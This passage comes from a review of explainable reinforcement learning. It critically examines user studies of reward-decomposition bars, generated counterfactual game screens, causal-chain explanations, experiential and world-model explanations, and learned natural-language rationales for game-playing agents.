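| Towns and cities damaged | −22 | −14 | −8 |
| Towns and cities destroyed | −15 | −9 | −6 |
| Q-value | 120 | 114 | +6 |

The totals are close, but the rewards that make them up differ. If it attacks the large fort, the agent expects to do more damage but destroy fewer forts, because the hard fight will reduce its health and it won't survive as long. Its shorter life also gives it fewer chances to harm its friends.

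In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed charting the differences directly. Because a long list of reward types can overwhelm people, they also gave a rule for shortening the chart:

1. Add up everything that counts against the chosen action. Here that is 25 + 8 + 6 = 39.
2. Take the advantages, largest first, until they exceed this sum. The 30 is not enough, but 30 + 12 = 42 is.
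3. Leave out the smallest of these advantages, which leaves 30. Take the disadvantages, largest first, until they exceed that. Here 25 + 8 = 33.

The user sees four reasons instead of six. The two disadvantages show why the 12 is needed, because without it they would outweigh the remaining advantage. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a minimal sufficient explanation. Anderson and colleagues' participants saw all six bars for each of the four possible attacks, or 24 bars at a time, rather than this shortened version.

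### Describing the agent's strategy

Anderson and colleagues ran their study with 124 students at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Most (97) had played strategy games for at least ten hours. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither, with 30 to 32 students in each group.

The saliency maps were more specific than most because each one covered a single property, such as size or health. The researchers changed one property of one object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or a large fort into a small one, and measured how much a Q-value changed. A fort could be bright on the size map and dark on the health map, a difference that blurring a patch of the screen can't reveal.

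After the 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the answers with the rubric discussed earlier. People who saw both explanations scored higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where the four basic concepts are worth 100. The researchers also compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not (p = 0.012), and everyone who saw maps with everyone who did not (p = 0.086).

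Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both bars and maps to do significantly better than those with no explanation. But they report no direct comparison between people who saw both and people who saw only bars, so this doesn't show that the combination was better than bars alone. The results for bars and for maps also both include the people who saw the combination. Those people could look at four rows of maps, one for each possible attack, while the group with only maps had a single row. The evidence that the bars helped is therefore fairly good, but it is uncertain what the maps contributed.

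Experience with strategy games correlated with better descriptions only among participants who did not see the reward bars (the correlation was −0.02 in the group that saw only bars). Newcomers may have learned from the bars what experienced players could work out for themselves, although each group included only a few newcomers.

### An agent afraid of harming its allies

The bars also showed that the agent expected heavy losses from damage to friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. This was a fault, because after training the agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues call the fault paranoia and trace it to the learning method. During training, the agent sometimes chose its target at random, and it still did so 10% of the time at the end. On a map with two friends and two enemies, that means attacking a friend by accident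 about once in 20 decisions. The Q-values included the losses from these accidents, even though the trained agent no longer made random choices.

The participant who gave the best description worked out that the agent had learned to assign some value to its own destruction, because staying alive meant risking more damage to its allies.

Only eight people mentioned the agent's paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that all eight came from that half of the participants. But people without bars could only have guessed at these expected losses from the agent's behavior. The more informative result is that 54 of the 62 people with bars did not mention the fault, so displaying it was not enough to make most people notice it or think it worth reporting.

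### Predicting the next attack

The better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between the 14 decisions, and no group improved as the study went on. One or the other of the two groups with bars was the most accurate on five decisions, and the group with only maps was the most accurate on another five.

The bars seemed most useful on the three maps with an enemy tank. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and both groups with bars predicted this better than both groups without. On the hardest of the three maps, 13 of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen bars, although the paper also reports that 77% were wrong, which would leave 28 or 29 people right, not 19. None of the six reward types was for damaging a tank, so the labels on the bars alone may have hinted that the agent would ignore tanks.

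On two other maps, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. Everyone who saw only the reward bars got one of these maps wrong. Some people who saw both explanations got it right by combining the expected rewards with the agent's attention to its own health, which they had seen in the saliency maps.

Participants also explained each prediction. Those who had bars often tried to imagine the next set of bars and work out the attack from that. People with only bars did this an average of 3.5 times, compared with 1.0 for people with only maps. People with only bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than the other groups did, 9.1 times compared with 11.6 for people with no explanation. So the bars changed how people reasoned, and may also have drawn their attention away from the game, which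 contained the information about the next attack.

### Too much information

On three decisions, people who saw both explanations had the lowest accuracy and people who saw no explanation had the highest. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. One person with both explanations tried to combine the tank's health, the status of each object and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. Someone with no explanation got the same decision right just by picking the weakest enemy.

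However, with four groups and 14 decisions, chance alone would put each group last three or four times. The evidence on time and effort is stronger:

- People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with ten in the other three groups together.
- At every decision, they took longer than the researchers had estimated by adding the extra time for bars and the extra time for maps.
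- They also felt more time pressure than the sum of the two explanations would predict (p = 0.015).
- People who saw bars, with or without maps, found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

Part of the extra time may come from the additional rows of maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on request, because on some maps nearly everyone could predict the attack without one.

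### Ranking an agent's priorities

In 2022, Septon and colleagues tested the bars with a more suitable task. For each pair of rewards, such as speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged agents in the Highway driving simulator and 159 judged agents in Pacman. In a two-by-two design, participants saw either states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states drawn at random from the agent's play, with or without reward bars.

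| Comparison | Highway | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Bars or no bars, random states | Bars better (p = 0.014) | Bars better (p < 0.001) |
| Bars or no bars, HIGHLIGHTS states | Bars better (p = 0.018) | Bars better (p < 0.001) |
| HIGHLIGHTS or random states, no bars | No significant difference | HIGHLIGHTS better (p = 0.002) |
| HIGHLIGHTS or random states, with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |

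The bars helped in both environments, whichever states people saw. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only for people who didn't see the bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that highway driving gives agents few ways to behave differently, so the choice of states matters less there.

They also saw signs that combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS helps when an agent's preferences are close. For the "Fast and Furious" driver, whose rewards for speeding up and changing lanes were fairly close, people were right 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. The confidence intervals for the two highest figures overlap considerably, so this is only a possibility for further research to test.

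Septon and colleagues question their own result because the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. Participants had to rank the rewards, and the bars displayed a number for each one. One participant explained an answer by saying that the graph clearly showed a preference for normal pills, followed by power pills. That person may have learned to read the chart without learning anything else about the agent. The overlap between the task and the bars was greater in Pacman, because the researchers had determined the right answers partly by inspecting the agents' Q-values, the same numbers that the bars display.

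People who look only at the tallest bar can also get the wrong reason for a move. Suppose Pacman expects 50 from normal pills and 2 from blue ghosts if he goes up, and 49 and 8 if he goes down. He goes down, because 57 is more than 52. The bar for pills is about six times as tall as the bar for ghosts, but he goes down because of the ghosts, since he would expect slightly more from pills by going up. People need to see the bars for both actions to work this out. Participants in the Highway study saw the bars for every action, but those in the Pacman study saw them only for the action the agent took.

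The study is good evidence that people can use the bars to learn what an agent values, but weak evidence that they understand the agent more broadly. Testing broader understanding would require asking about something the bars don't display, such as the agent's action in a new situation. When Anderson and colleagues did this, they found no consistent benefit.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Huber and colleagues note that participants reached about 60% of the maximum score with reward bars in Septon and colleagues' study and 50% with counterfactual images in their own. The tasks differed, and the bars came closer to showing participants the answer.

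The bars had little effect on how people felt. In Highway, satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the groups. In Pacman, people who saw bars, HIGHLIGHTS or both rated their satisfaction at about 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for people who saw neither.

### Bars combined with videos of the outcome

A bar for "changing lanes" does not show what the car will do. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, therefore combined the bars with short videos that compare what followed the agent's choice with what would have followed its second-best choice. They used three driving agents and again asked which rewards each one cared about more. In one study each of 115 people saw a single kind of explanation, and in another each of 49 people saw three kinds. These are the shares of correct answers:

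| Explanation | 115 people, one kind each | 49 people, three kinds each |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of the two outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies (p < 0.001). How the other scores compare with guessing depends on which answers participants could choose. Amitai and colleagues describe bars alone as better than guessing, which would be true if participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, but not if they had to pick one of two rewards.

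The gain may come from the extra bars rather than the videos. According to the paper's description, people with only bars saw them for the agent's chosen action, while people with the combination also saw them for the second-best action. The second set of bars lets people see which reward made the difference, as in the example of the pills and the ghosts. A group with both sets of bars and no videos would have shown whether the videos contributed to the gain.

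The combined explanation helped participants most, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last of the three kinds, and one called it "too confusing". Videos alone were the first choice of 28 participants. The extra information improved accuracy here but not in the strategy game. The amount probably matters. The driving agents had three types of reward, so the combined display had six bars and a video, compared with 24 bars and several rows of maps in the strategy game.

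### Bars that are wrong about the game

Even bars that are faithful to the agent can be wrong about the rewards it will collect. The paranoid tank is one example, and the cause lies in how the agent learns. After each step, it corrects the Q-value for each type of reward:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

This is the earlier learning rule with the reward split by type. The question is which next action a′ to use, and Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three answers:

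| Method | Next action used in the correction | What the bars describe |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | The one the agent takes in training, even if random | An agent that still makes random moves |
| HRA | The best one for that type of reward alone | Several imaginary agents, each after one reward |
| drQ | The one with the highest total | The agent as it acts after training |

Anderson and colleagues used SARSA. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA causes a different problem in a small grid with treasure, gold, a monster and cliffs. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points, but instead of moving up to take it, it kept moving right into a wall until the game ended.

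The bars showed that the agent expected 15 points and no gold from moving up, because taking the treasure would end the game. After moving right, it could still go for either the treasure or the gold. The Q-value for each reward was calculated as if the agent would go for that one. Adding the two Q-values therefore counted both rewards, which is why moving right always looked better. The case also shows how an expert can use the bars to find a fault that is hard to explain from the agent's behavior alone.

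drQ uses the same next action when calculating the value of every reward type, so this conflict can't arise. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ reaches the correct value for each type when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the neural network version and SARSA both came very close to the correct values in the grid.

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, as did Amitai and colleagues. In driving, the bar for changing lanes may therefore show the reward expected if the car went on to change lanes as often as possible, even if the real agent soon settles into the right-hand lane. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the reward did not make the driving agent earn less, but that doesn't establish that its bars were accurate. Researchers can test the bars by running the agent many times from the same state and comparing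 the average reward of each type with its bar.

Users also need to know the difference between what the agent expects and what will happen. Anderson and colleagues told participants that the bars were "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". A person who takes the prediction as fact will expect the tank to harm its friends. Researchers can detect this misunderstanding by asking participants separately what the agent expects and what will happen.

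### Agents built for the purpose

Developers usually have to plan for reward decomposition before training, because the agent must receive each type of reward separately. This is easy in some tasks, such as Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the reward splits into eight parts, including fuel, crashing and the angle of the craft, but a reward given only for winning can't be split this way. The learning method can also affect performance. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with SARSA or drQ learned to land safely, while the HRA agent got steadily worse.

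*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to decompose an existing reward function. Given the function's code and a short description of the task, the model rewrites the code to return each component separately and gives each one a concise name. This saves programming work, but somebody still has to check that the names describe what the code rewards, since users will rely on them to interpret the bars.

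The reward names also make the method hard to test. In a goal-identification task such as the one by Towers and colleagues, a bar labeled "blue ghost" would nearly reveal the answer.

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan a benchmark in which a language model tries to repair deliberately broken agents. Reward decomposition will be among the first methods tested, though its labels don't directly show how to repair an agent. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair recovers. If a healthy agent earns 100, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. The researchers will compare each method with no explanation, and they predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by pointing to a symptom rather than the cause.

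Two of their planned faults show how that could happen with reward bars. An agent in a small grid should earn 10 for a large treasure, with a discount factor of 0.99. One fault cuts the reward to 1.5, and another cuts the discount factor to 0.3, which makes the agent shortsighted. For a treasure that the agent would reach on its third step, the bar should be about 9.8. It falls to 1.5 with the first fault and 0.9 with the second, so in both cases the developer sees that the agent hardly values the treasure. If the agent is right next to the treasure, the bar is 1.5 with the reduced reward but 10 with the reduced discount factor. A developer can therefore tell the faults apart by looking at a second state, and the benchmark allows this because the model can use an explanation method repeatedly.

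Rachum and colleagues have not yet run the benchmark, and a language model may use a chart differently from a person. They propose interviewing about 12 experienced programmers to see whether people find the same explanations useful.

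## Counterfactual and causal explanations: showing people why the agent did not act otherwise

Reward bars show what the agent expected from each move, but not what would have had to be different for it to choose another. Researchers have tested three ways of telling people. At the junction where Pacman goes right for the power pill, they would look like this:

| Form | Answer to "Why didn't it go left?" |
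|---|---|
| Changed state | A picture of the junction with a second ghost near the power pill, in which the agent goes left |
| Causal chain | "Eating the power pill turns the ghosts blue, and eating blue ghosts earns points" |
| Forecast | "Going left would have brought ten pills and no ghost" |

Counterfactual and causal explanations have often helped people predict an agent's actions or find out why it failed. The one study that also asked people to choose between agents found no benefit on that task.

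### Drawing a state in which the agent acts differently

In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber and colleagues give an example of how changing a state can reveal why an agent acted as it did. Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill, and a viewer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to learn the path. If the agent takes the shortest path when the ghost is removed from the picture, the ghost was the reason for the detour.

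When an agent plays from screen images, a program has to draw the changed screen. Olson and colleagues compress the original screen with one network, while a second network is trained to predict the agent's action from the compressed version. The first network is trained to make that prediction fail, so it keeps the scene but discards information about the choice of action. A third network redraws the screen from the compressed version and a new set of action probabilities. Objects that the agent ignores don't affect its action, so they should stay the same.

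They tested the images on people without expertise in machine learning, using the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Some participants saw similar images from the real game instead. People were better at identifying the flawed agent with the generated images than with the real ones or no explanation. Real images probably made the task harder because two moments from a game differ in many ways at once.

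However, most of the generated images were wrong about the agent. Huber and colleagues later measured their validity, which is the share of images in which the agent takes the requested action when it is given the image as input. They compared the older method with their own:

| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL | If the request made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded for the game score | 28% | 59% | 20% |
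| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 17% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 17% | 53% | 17% |

The last column is one divided by the number of actions, which assumes that the researchers requested each action equally often. The older method was barely better than this value for most of the agents. People could still find the blind spot, because the ship stayed the same even when an image was wrong about the agent's action.

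GANterfactual-RL sorts recorded screens by the action the agent took in them, then trains a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. The new screen must look realistic and fit the requested action, and the network must be able to turn it back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. A second network checks whether the screen fits the action, but it only imitates the agent, so a screen can pass this check without changing what the agent does.

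Huber and colleagues also prepared the training data by removing duplicate screens and balancing the number of examples for each action, among other steps. Without this preparation, validity fell from 59% to 45% for the agent rewarded for the game score.

The test setup may have lowered the figures. These agents take the last four frames of the game as input, which lets them detect movement, but the method generates only one frame. The researchers gave the agent four copies of that frame, so nothing in the scene appeared to move.

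### What a validity rate of 59% means for the viewer

An invalid image gives the viewer a false reason for the agent's choice. At the junction, the agent goes left if the chance of being caught on the right rises from 25% to about 33%. Suppose the program draws a second ghost that raises this chance only to 30%. The Q-value of going right falls from 7.9 to 6.8, which is still above the 6.5 for going left. The caption says that the agent would go left, but it would still go right. A viewer who believes the caption will think the agent is more cautious than it is.

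Participants in the *GANterfactual-RL* study saw five images for each of three Pacman agents. If the measured validity rates applied to those images, about seven of the 15 were invalid, and participants couldn't tell which. Even for the agent with the highest validity rate, the chance that all five images were valid was 0.59⁵, or 7%. The true number of invalid images may differ, because the study used states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and requested only certain actions.

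This problem is easier to fix than most faults in explanations. The program can give each image to the agent and discard those that don't produce the requested action. Some states would then have no explanation, and researchers should report how many.

Even a valid image may not show the alternative the viewer was wondering about. To avoid overloading people, Huber and colleagues showed only one changed state for each original. At an intersection, the program picked the alternative direction at random, so someone wondering why Pacman did not go left might have seen what would make him go down.

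### Identifying what matters to a Pacman agent

After exclusions, the study had 81 participants, who all saw the same original states. One group also saw changed states from the older method, another saw changed states from GANterfactual-RL, and the control group saw no changed states. A slider gradually blended each original into its changed version.

For each agent, participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pacman did not affect the score, because every agent relied on his position.

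| | No changed states | Older method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Mean score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older images (p = 0.038). Picking one random object other than Pacman for each agent would score 0.6 on average, so the control group had learned very little from the original states.

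The captions on the older images were often false, so these images work somewhat like a placebo, although they also looked different from the newer ones and changed more of the screen. People who saw the older images scored 0.38 more than the control group, and people who saw the newer images scored another 0.47. Part of the total gain may therefore come from seeing objects change, whether or not the caption was right about what the agent would do. The task rewarded people for naming the right object and did not test whether they knew when the agent would change its action.

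The better understanding did not help people choose between agents. For each pair, participants said which agent would score more points and which would survive longer. The groups did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues point out that people also need to know which strategies work in the game:

| Agent | Average score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the game score | 2,036 | 708 |
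| Rewarded for power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Rewarded for surviving | 944 | 6,490 |

The agent that survived about nine times as long as the others scored the fewest points. Someone who correctly concluded that it avoids ghosts could easily expect it to score more than the others.

People were also less satisfied when they saw changed states than when they saw none. On a five-point scale, the control group rated its satisfaction at 3.77 and the group with the older images at 3.20 (p = 0.004). The newer images were expected to raise satisfaction, but the difference went strongly the other way (p = 0.996 for the predicted increase). Participants in both image groups complained of visual artifacts, and one wrote that the images would have worked better with "fewer or no artifacts".

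### Following a chain from an action to a goal

A causal chain explains an action by what it leads to. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) generated such chains for an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train an army and attack the enemy.

The action influence model is a diagram of how variables in the game, such as the number of barracks, affect one another. Each arrow from one variable to another is labeled with the action that makes the first affect the second. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army when the agent trains marines. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and a program fits an equation to each effect while the agent learns to play.

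Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and it builds another supply depot. A user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program finds the answer in four steps:

1. It follows the arrows from the action the agent took. Supply depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings.
2. It follows the arrows from the action the user asked about. Barracks also lead to a larger army and the same goal.
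3. It uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would have been the better choice. Here that is three supply depots instead of one.
4. It keeps what differs between the two cases and adds the goal.

The user reads that the agent prefers to build a supply depot to have more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The explanation leaves out the numbers one and three, so the user doesn't learn when the agent would switch to building barracks.

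Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly into four groups. One group saw only the game. Another saw simpler explanations that named a variable the action was likely to increase. The other two saw causal chains, one in a standard version and one in a more detailed version. Participants watched five clips and could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

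| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Difference from standard causal chains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard causal chains | 10.90 | |
| Detailed causal chains | 10.20 | Not significant (p = 0.735) |
| Variable the action increases | 8.97 | p = 0.034 |
| None | 8.53 | p = 0.006 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, almost as much as the group without explanations. When only correct answers are counted, people with the standard chains got 68% right and people without explanations got 53%. The simpler explanations are a useful control because they also gave people something to read about each action. The extra detail did not help, and the detailed chains were not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097).

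The chains had no significant effect on trust, which participants rated by how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case higher trust would have been a mistake. People with the standard chains also did not rate their understanding significantly higher, although they predicted better.

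### Explaining what an action makes possible

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies a weakness in the original chains. The equations describe how the game works, so they show why an action would be useful but not why the agent chose it. An agent that built supply depots out of a useless habit would still get a sensible explanation for building them.

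The paper replaces the equations with a decision tree trained to copy the agent. In StarCraft II the tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions, but in a task where a robot learns to walk on two legs it predicted only 68%. An explanation based on the tree is closer to the agent's own rule only where the tree copies the agent well.

The other change came from a preliminary study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behavior. They often explained an action by a later one that it made possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. The new explanations therefore include the later action. For example, the agent trains a marine because it has fewer than the ideal 18 units, and more units will enable it to attack.

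In the main study, 90 people each worked through three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation for each. Thirty people saw each combination and answered four questions about it:

| Scenario | No explanation | Original chains | Chains with the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

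The new chains were better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than the original chains only when people worked with the agent. Participants in that scenario also had a different task: they chose what they should do next to help, instead of predicting the agent's action. Knowing what the agent is preparing for is especially useful there, since a partner can help with the next step.

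The study also gives weaker support for the original chains than the 2020 experiment did. When the researchers compared scores per person, the original chains were not significantly better than no explanation in any scenario (p = 0.056, 0.169 and 0.537). Scores were higher with the chains in all three, so a modest benefit remains possible. Another analysis found a significant benefit in the fighting scenario (p = 0.019), but it treated the 120 answers in each cell as independent, even though each person gave four of them and people who get one right tend to get others right.

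### Learning the chain from recorded games

Both versions need someone to draw the causal diagram. *CausalXRL* (2026) instead learns the diagram's arrows from recorded games of MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game. Experts still choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type. The program then estimates how changing one variable would affect another with the rest held constant. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

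One of its diagrams has an arrow from the agent's barracks to its ranged units, and another from the ranged units to the enemy's heavy units. The second arrow represents a negative effect, which suggests that the agent can use ranged units to destroy heavy ones. The agent did this in the game that followed.

Eight players, each with more than seven years of experience in strategy games, tested the diagrams. They answered 8 out of 8 questions correctly with a diagram of the current state, and 4 out of 8 in the control condition, where they saw how much each feature contributed and could look back at earlier states. If each player answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four did better with the diagram and none did worse. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.125).

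The questions also suited the diagrams. One was about which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the arrows show this kind of effect. The experts gave the diagrams average trust ratings of 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5, but they did not rate the control condition, so the two cannot be compared on trust. *CausalXRL* describes the study as exploratory.

Even the experts needed some help. One player thought the arrows contradicted each other because they showed heavy units reducing ranged units and ranged units reducing heavy ones. After the experimenter explained, the player understood that the agent was choosing between two ways of spending its resources.

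### Forecasting the path not taken

To answer "why didn't it go up?", a program can simulate going up and compare the result with the path the agent took. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an extra network for each source of reward or danger. The network learns the influence U of its source c:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

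This resembles the learning rule for Q-values, except that it counts a penalty as a positive amount. A large value means the source is close, whether it is good or bad. The first experiment used a discount factor of 0.5. A danger with a penalty of 1 therefore has an influence of 1 when it is one step away, 0.5 at two steps and 0.25 at three.

Suppose the path up passes a dangerous object at distances of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3 steps. The average influence is (0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.5. If the path down stays at least four steps away, its average is at most 0.125. Based on this difference, the program explains that the path up passes through a region influenced by the dangerous objects and that going down "feels safer".

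The "max" in the formula means the number is calculated as if the agent heads straight for the source, even when the source is a danger. The number therefore measures how easily the agent could reach the danger. This differs from the risk that it will, because an agent that never makes a mistake could safely walk past.

In the experiment, 81 people watched an agent cross a room to a green square. Some of the colored objects were dangerous, but participants did not know which. They first guessed whether the agent would go up or down, and the researchers then assigned the dangerous color so that the guess was always wrong. After seeing an explanation, participants made two more predictions. The percentages show how many got both right:

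| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 67% |
| Map of the highest Q-value in each cell | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 55% |

Only the difference from the group without an explanation was significant. The paper's abstract also claims that people predicted better than with other standard explanations, but the study did not establish an advantage over the Q-values. With about 20 people per group, it could easily have missed a real one.

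The task also required people to learn only one fact, the color to avoid, which the experiential explanation named and the Q-values did not. People found the experiential explanations easier to understand than either alternative but did not give them the highest trust ratings.

The networks are only partly faithful to the agent. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined them to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were correct 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one source had a strong influence. They also built explanations for Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft with many kinds of reward. For that game, they compared the networks' values with the agent's own but reported no results from people.

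### Showing what the agent expected to find

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), the user names the action they wanted, and the world model predicts its result. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, works backward from that result to the state that should have come before it. The user sees a picture of this changed state, which is meant to show what the agent needed to find to act as the user wanted.

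In one study, 70 people had to work out what researchers had changed in a kitchen in Crafter where an agent was trying to make coffee. The recipe used ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the kitchen had been altered and the agent failed or took an inefficient route. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots from it, and one group also saw what the agent expected at each of these moments. Participants then picked an object and a description of what had happened to it from 16 combinations, only one of which was correct.

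| What the researchers changed | With expected states (37 people) | Without (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. In the last one, people who were not shown the expected states did worse than the 6% they would have scored by guessing, presumably because they did not suspect an object that had no part in the recipe. The explanations also lowered the mental effort people reported and did not significantly change the time they took (3.55 minutes per scenario compared with 3.68).

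These are some of the largest gains from any explanation of an RL agent, but the agents were unusually easy to explain. Singh and colleagues trained each one in a single, unchanging kitchen to make it fail when something moved. The agent therefore expected something close to a picture of the original kitchen, and participants could find the fault by comparing two pictures. A control group that saw a photograph of the original kitchen might have done just as well. An agent trained in many kitchens would not expect any single layout.

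The paper also reports no validity rate. The second model predicts which state could have come before the desired result, but the agent might not choose the desired action in that state. Giving each generated picture to the agent would test this.

People who saw the expected states reported more satisfaction and more trust (p = 0.034), even though both groups watched the same failures. The trust questions may have measured trust in the error reports instead, since one item was about whether people were wary of "the tool".

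### Prediction, diagnosis and choice

Causal chains have the best support as a way to help people predict an agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues compared them with a simpler explanation and with no explanation, and in half of the new clips people had to combine chains they had seen separately to work out the agent's behavior. The agent had only four actions and the study used a diagram that fit the game closely, so it is uncertain how well the method would work where nobody can draw such a diagram. When people have to coordinate with the agent, it seems worth naming the later action it is preparing for.

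Changed states have produced the clearest gains in diagnosis. People used them to find two faults, a ship the agent couldn't see and a kitchen that had changed, and both appeared as visible differences between pictures. A badly chosen reward might not be visible in this way. If Pacman chases ghosts because their reward is too high, a picture in which he stops chasing them shows how to change his behavior in that situation, but a developer still has to identify the reward as the cause.

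The *GANterfactual-RL* study is the only direct test of whether these explanations help people choose between agents, and it could reliably detect only a fairly large benefit. Even so, explanations of single decisions seem unlikely to help much with a choice that depends on whole games. The table of scores and survival times would have answered both of the study's questions directly. A buyer who has such figures can use changed states to examine what the figures leave out, such as whether the agent would still perform well if the ghosts behaved differently.

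## Natural-language rationales: convincing explanations that may not be accurate

A program can check a changed state by giving it to the agent, but it can't check a sentence such as "I went right to avoid the ghost" this way. People tend to like natural-language explanations, and some have helped people predict an agent's next action. Most of the user studies did not test whether the explanations gave the agent's own reasons.

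### Learning reasons from human players

Ehsan and colleagues generated rationales for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps between moving logs to cross a river. For their 2019 paper, 60 people played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move while they said aloud why they had made it. Software transcribed their reasons, and the players could correct the text. This gave the researchers reasons for more than 2,000 moves.

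A neural network of the kind usually used to translate between human languages then learned to write such reasons for new moves. Its input was a string of symbols for the objects on the board, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. From this, it generated a sentence one word at a time.

The network's input includes nothing about how the agent chose the move, such as its Q-values. If two agents make the same move in the same situation for different reasons, the network produces the same rationale for both. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this.

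They trained a focused version, which received only the seven-by-seven block of cells around the frog, and a complete version, which received the whole board. An RL agent needs only the smaller block to play well. For one move to the right, the focused version generated a rationale that there were cars to the left and in front, while the complete version's rationale was that the frog wanted to be more centered to have more time to react.

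*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system based on only 225 moves that 12 players had explained. The researchers turned these explanations into rules that generated artificial sentences, and trained the network on those sentences. Depending on the map, the network's sentence matched the correct rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. A sentence counted as correct if it fit what the players would have said in that situation, so this accuracy doesn't measure whether the sentences gave the agent's reasons.

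### What the Frogger studies measured

In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves in a disguised version of Frogger. The researchers told them to imagine that they depended on the robots to fetch their food. One robot gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationales (p = 0.006 against the announcements and p < 0.001 against the numbers). One participant said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

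This shows that people prefer getting an explanation to getting none. A robot that gave fluent but false reasons might have done just as well. Ehsan and colleagues proposed to test this in later work by adding more and more errors until people lost confidence.

The first of the two 2019 studies had 128 participants, half for each version of the network. They watched five moves and rated the network's rationale for each alongside the two benchmarks mentioned earlier, a random human rationale and the best human one. The ratings, on a five-point scale, covered four things:

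| Measure | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Whether the rationale made them confident that the character could do its task |
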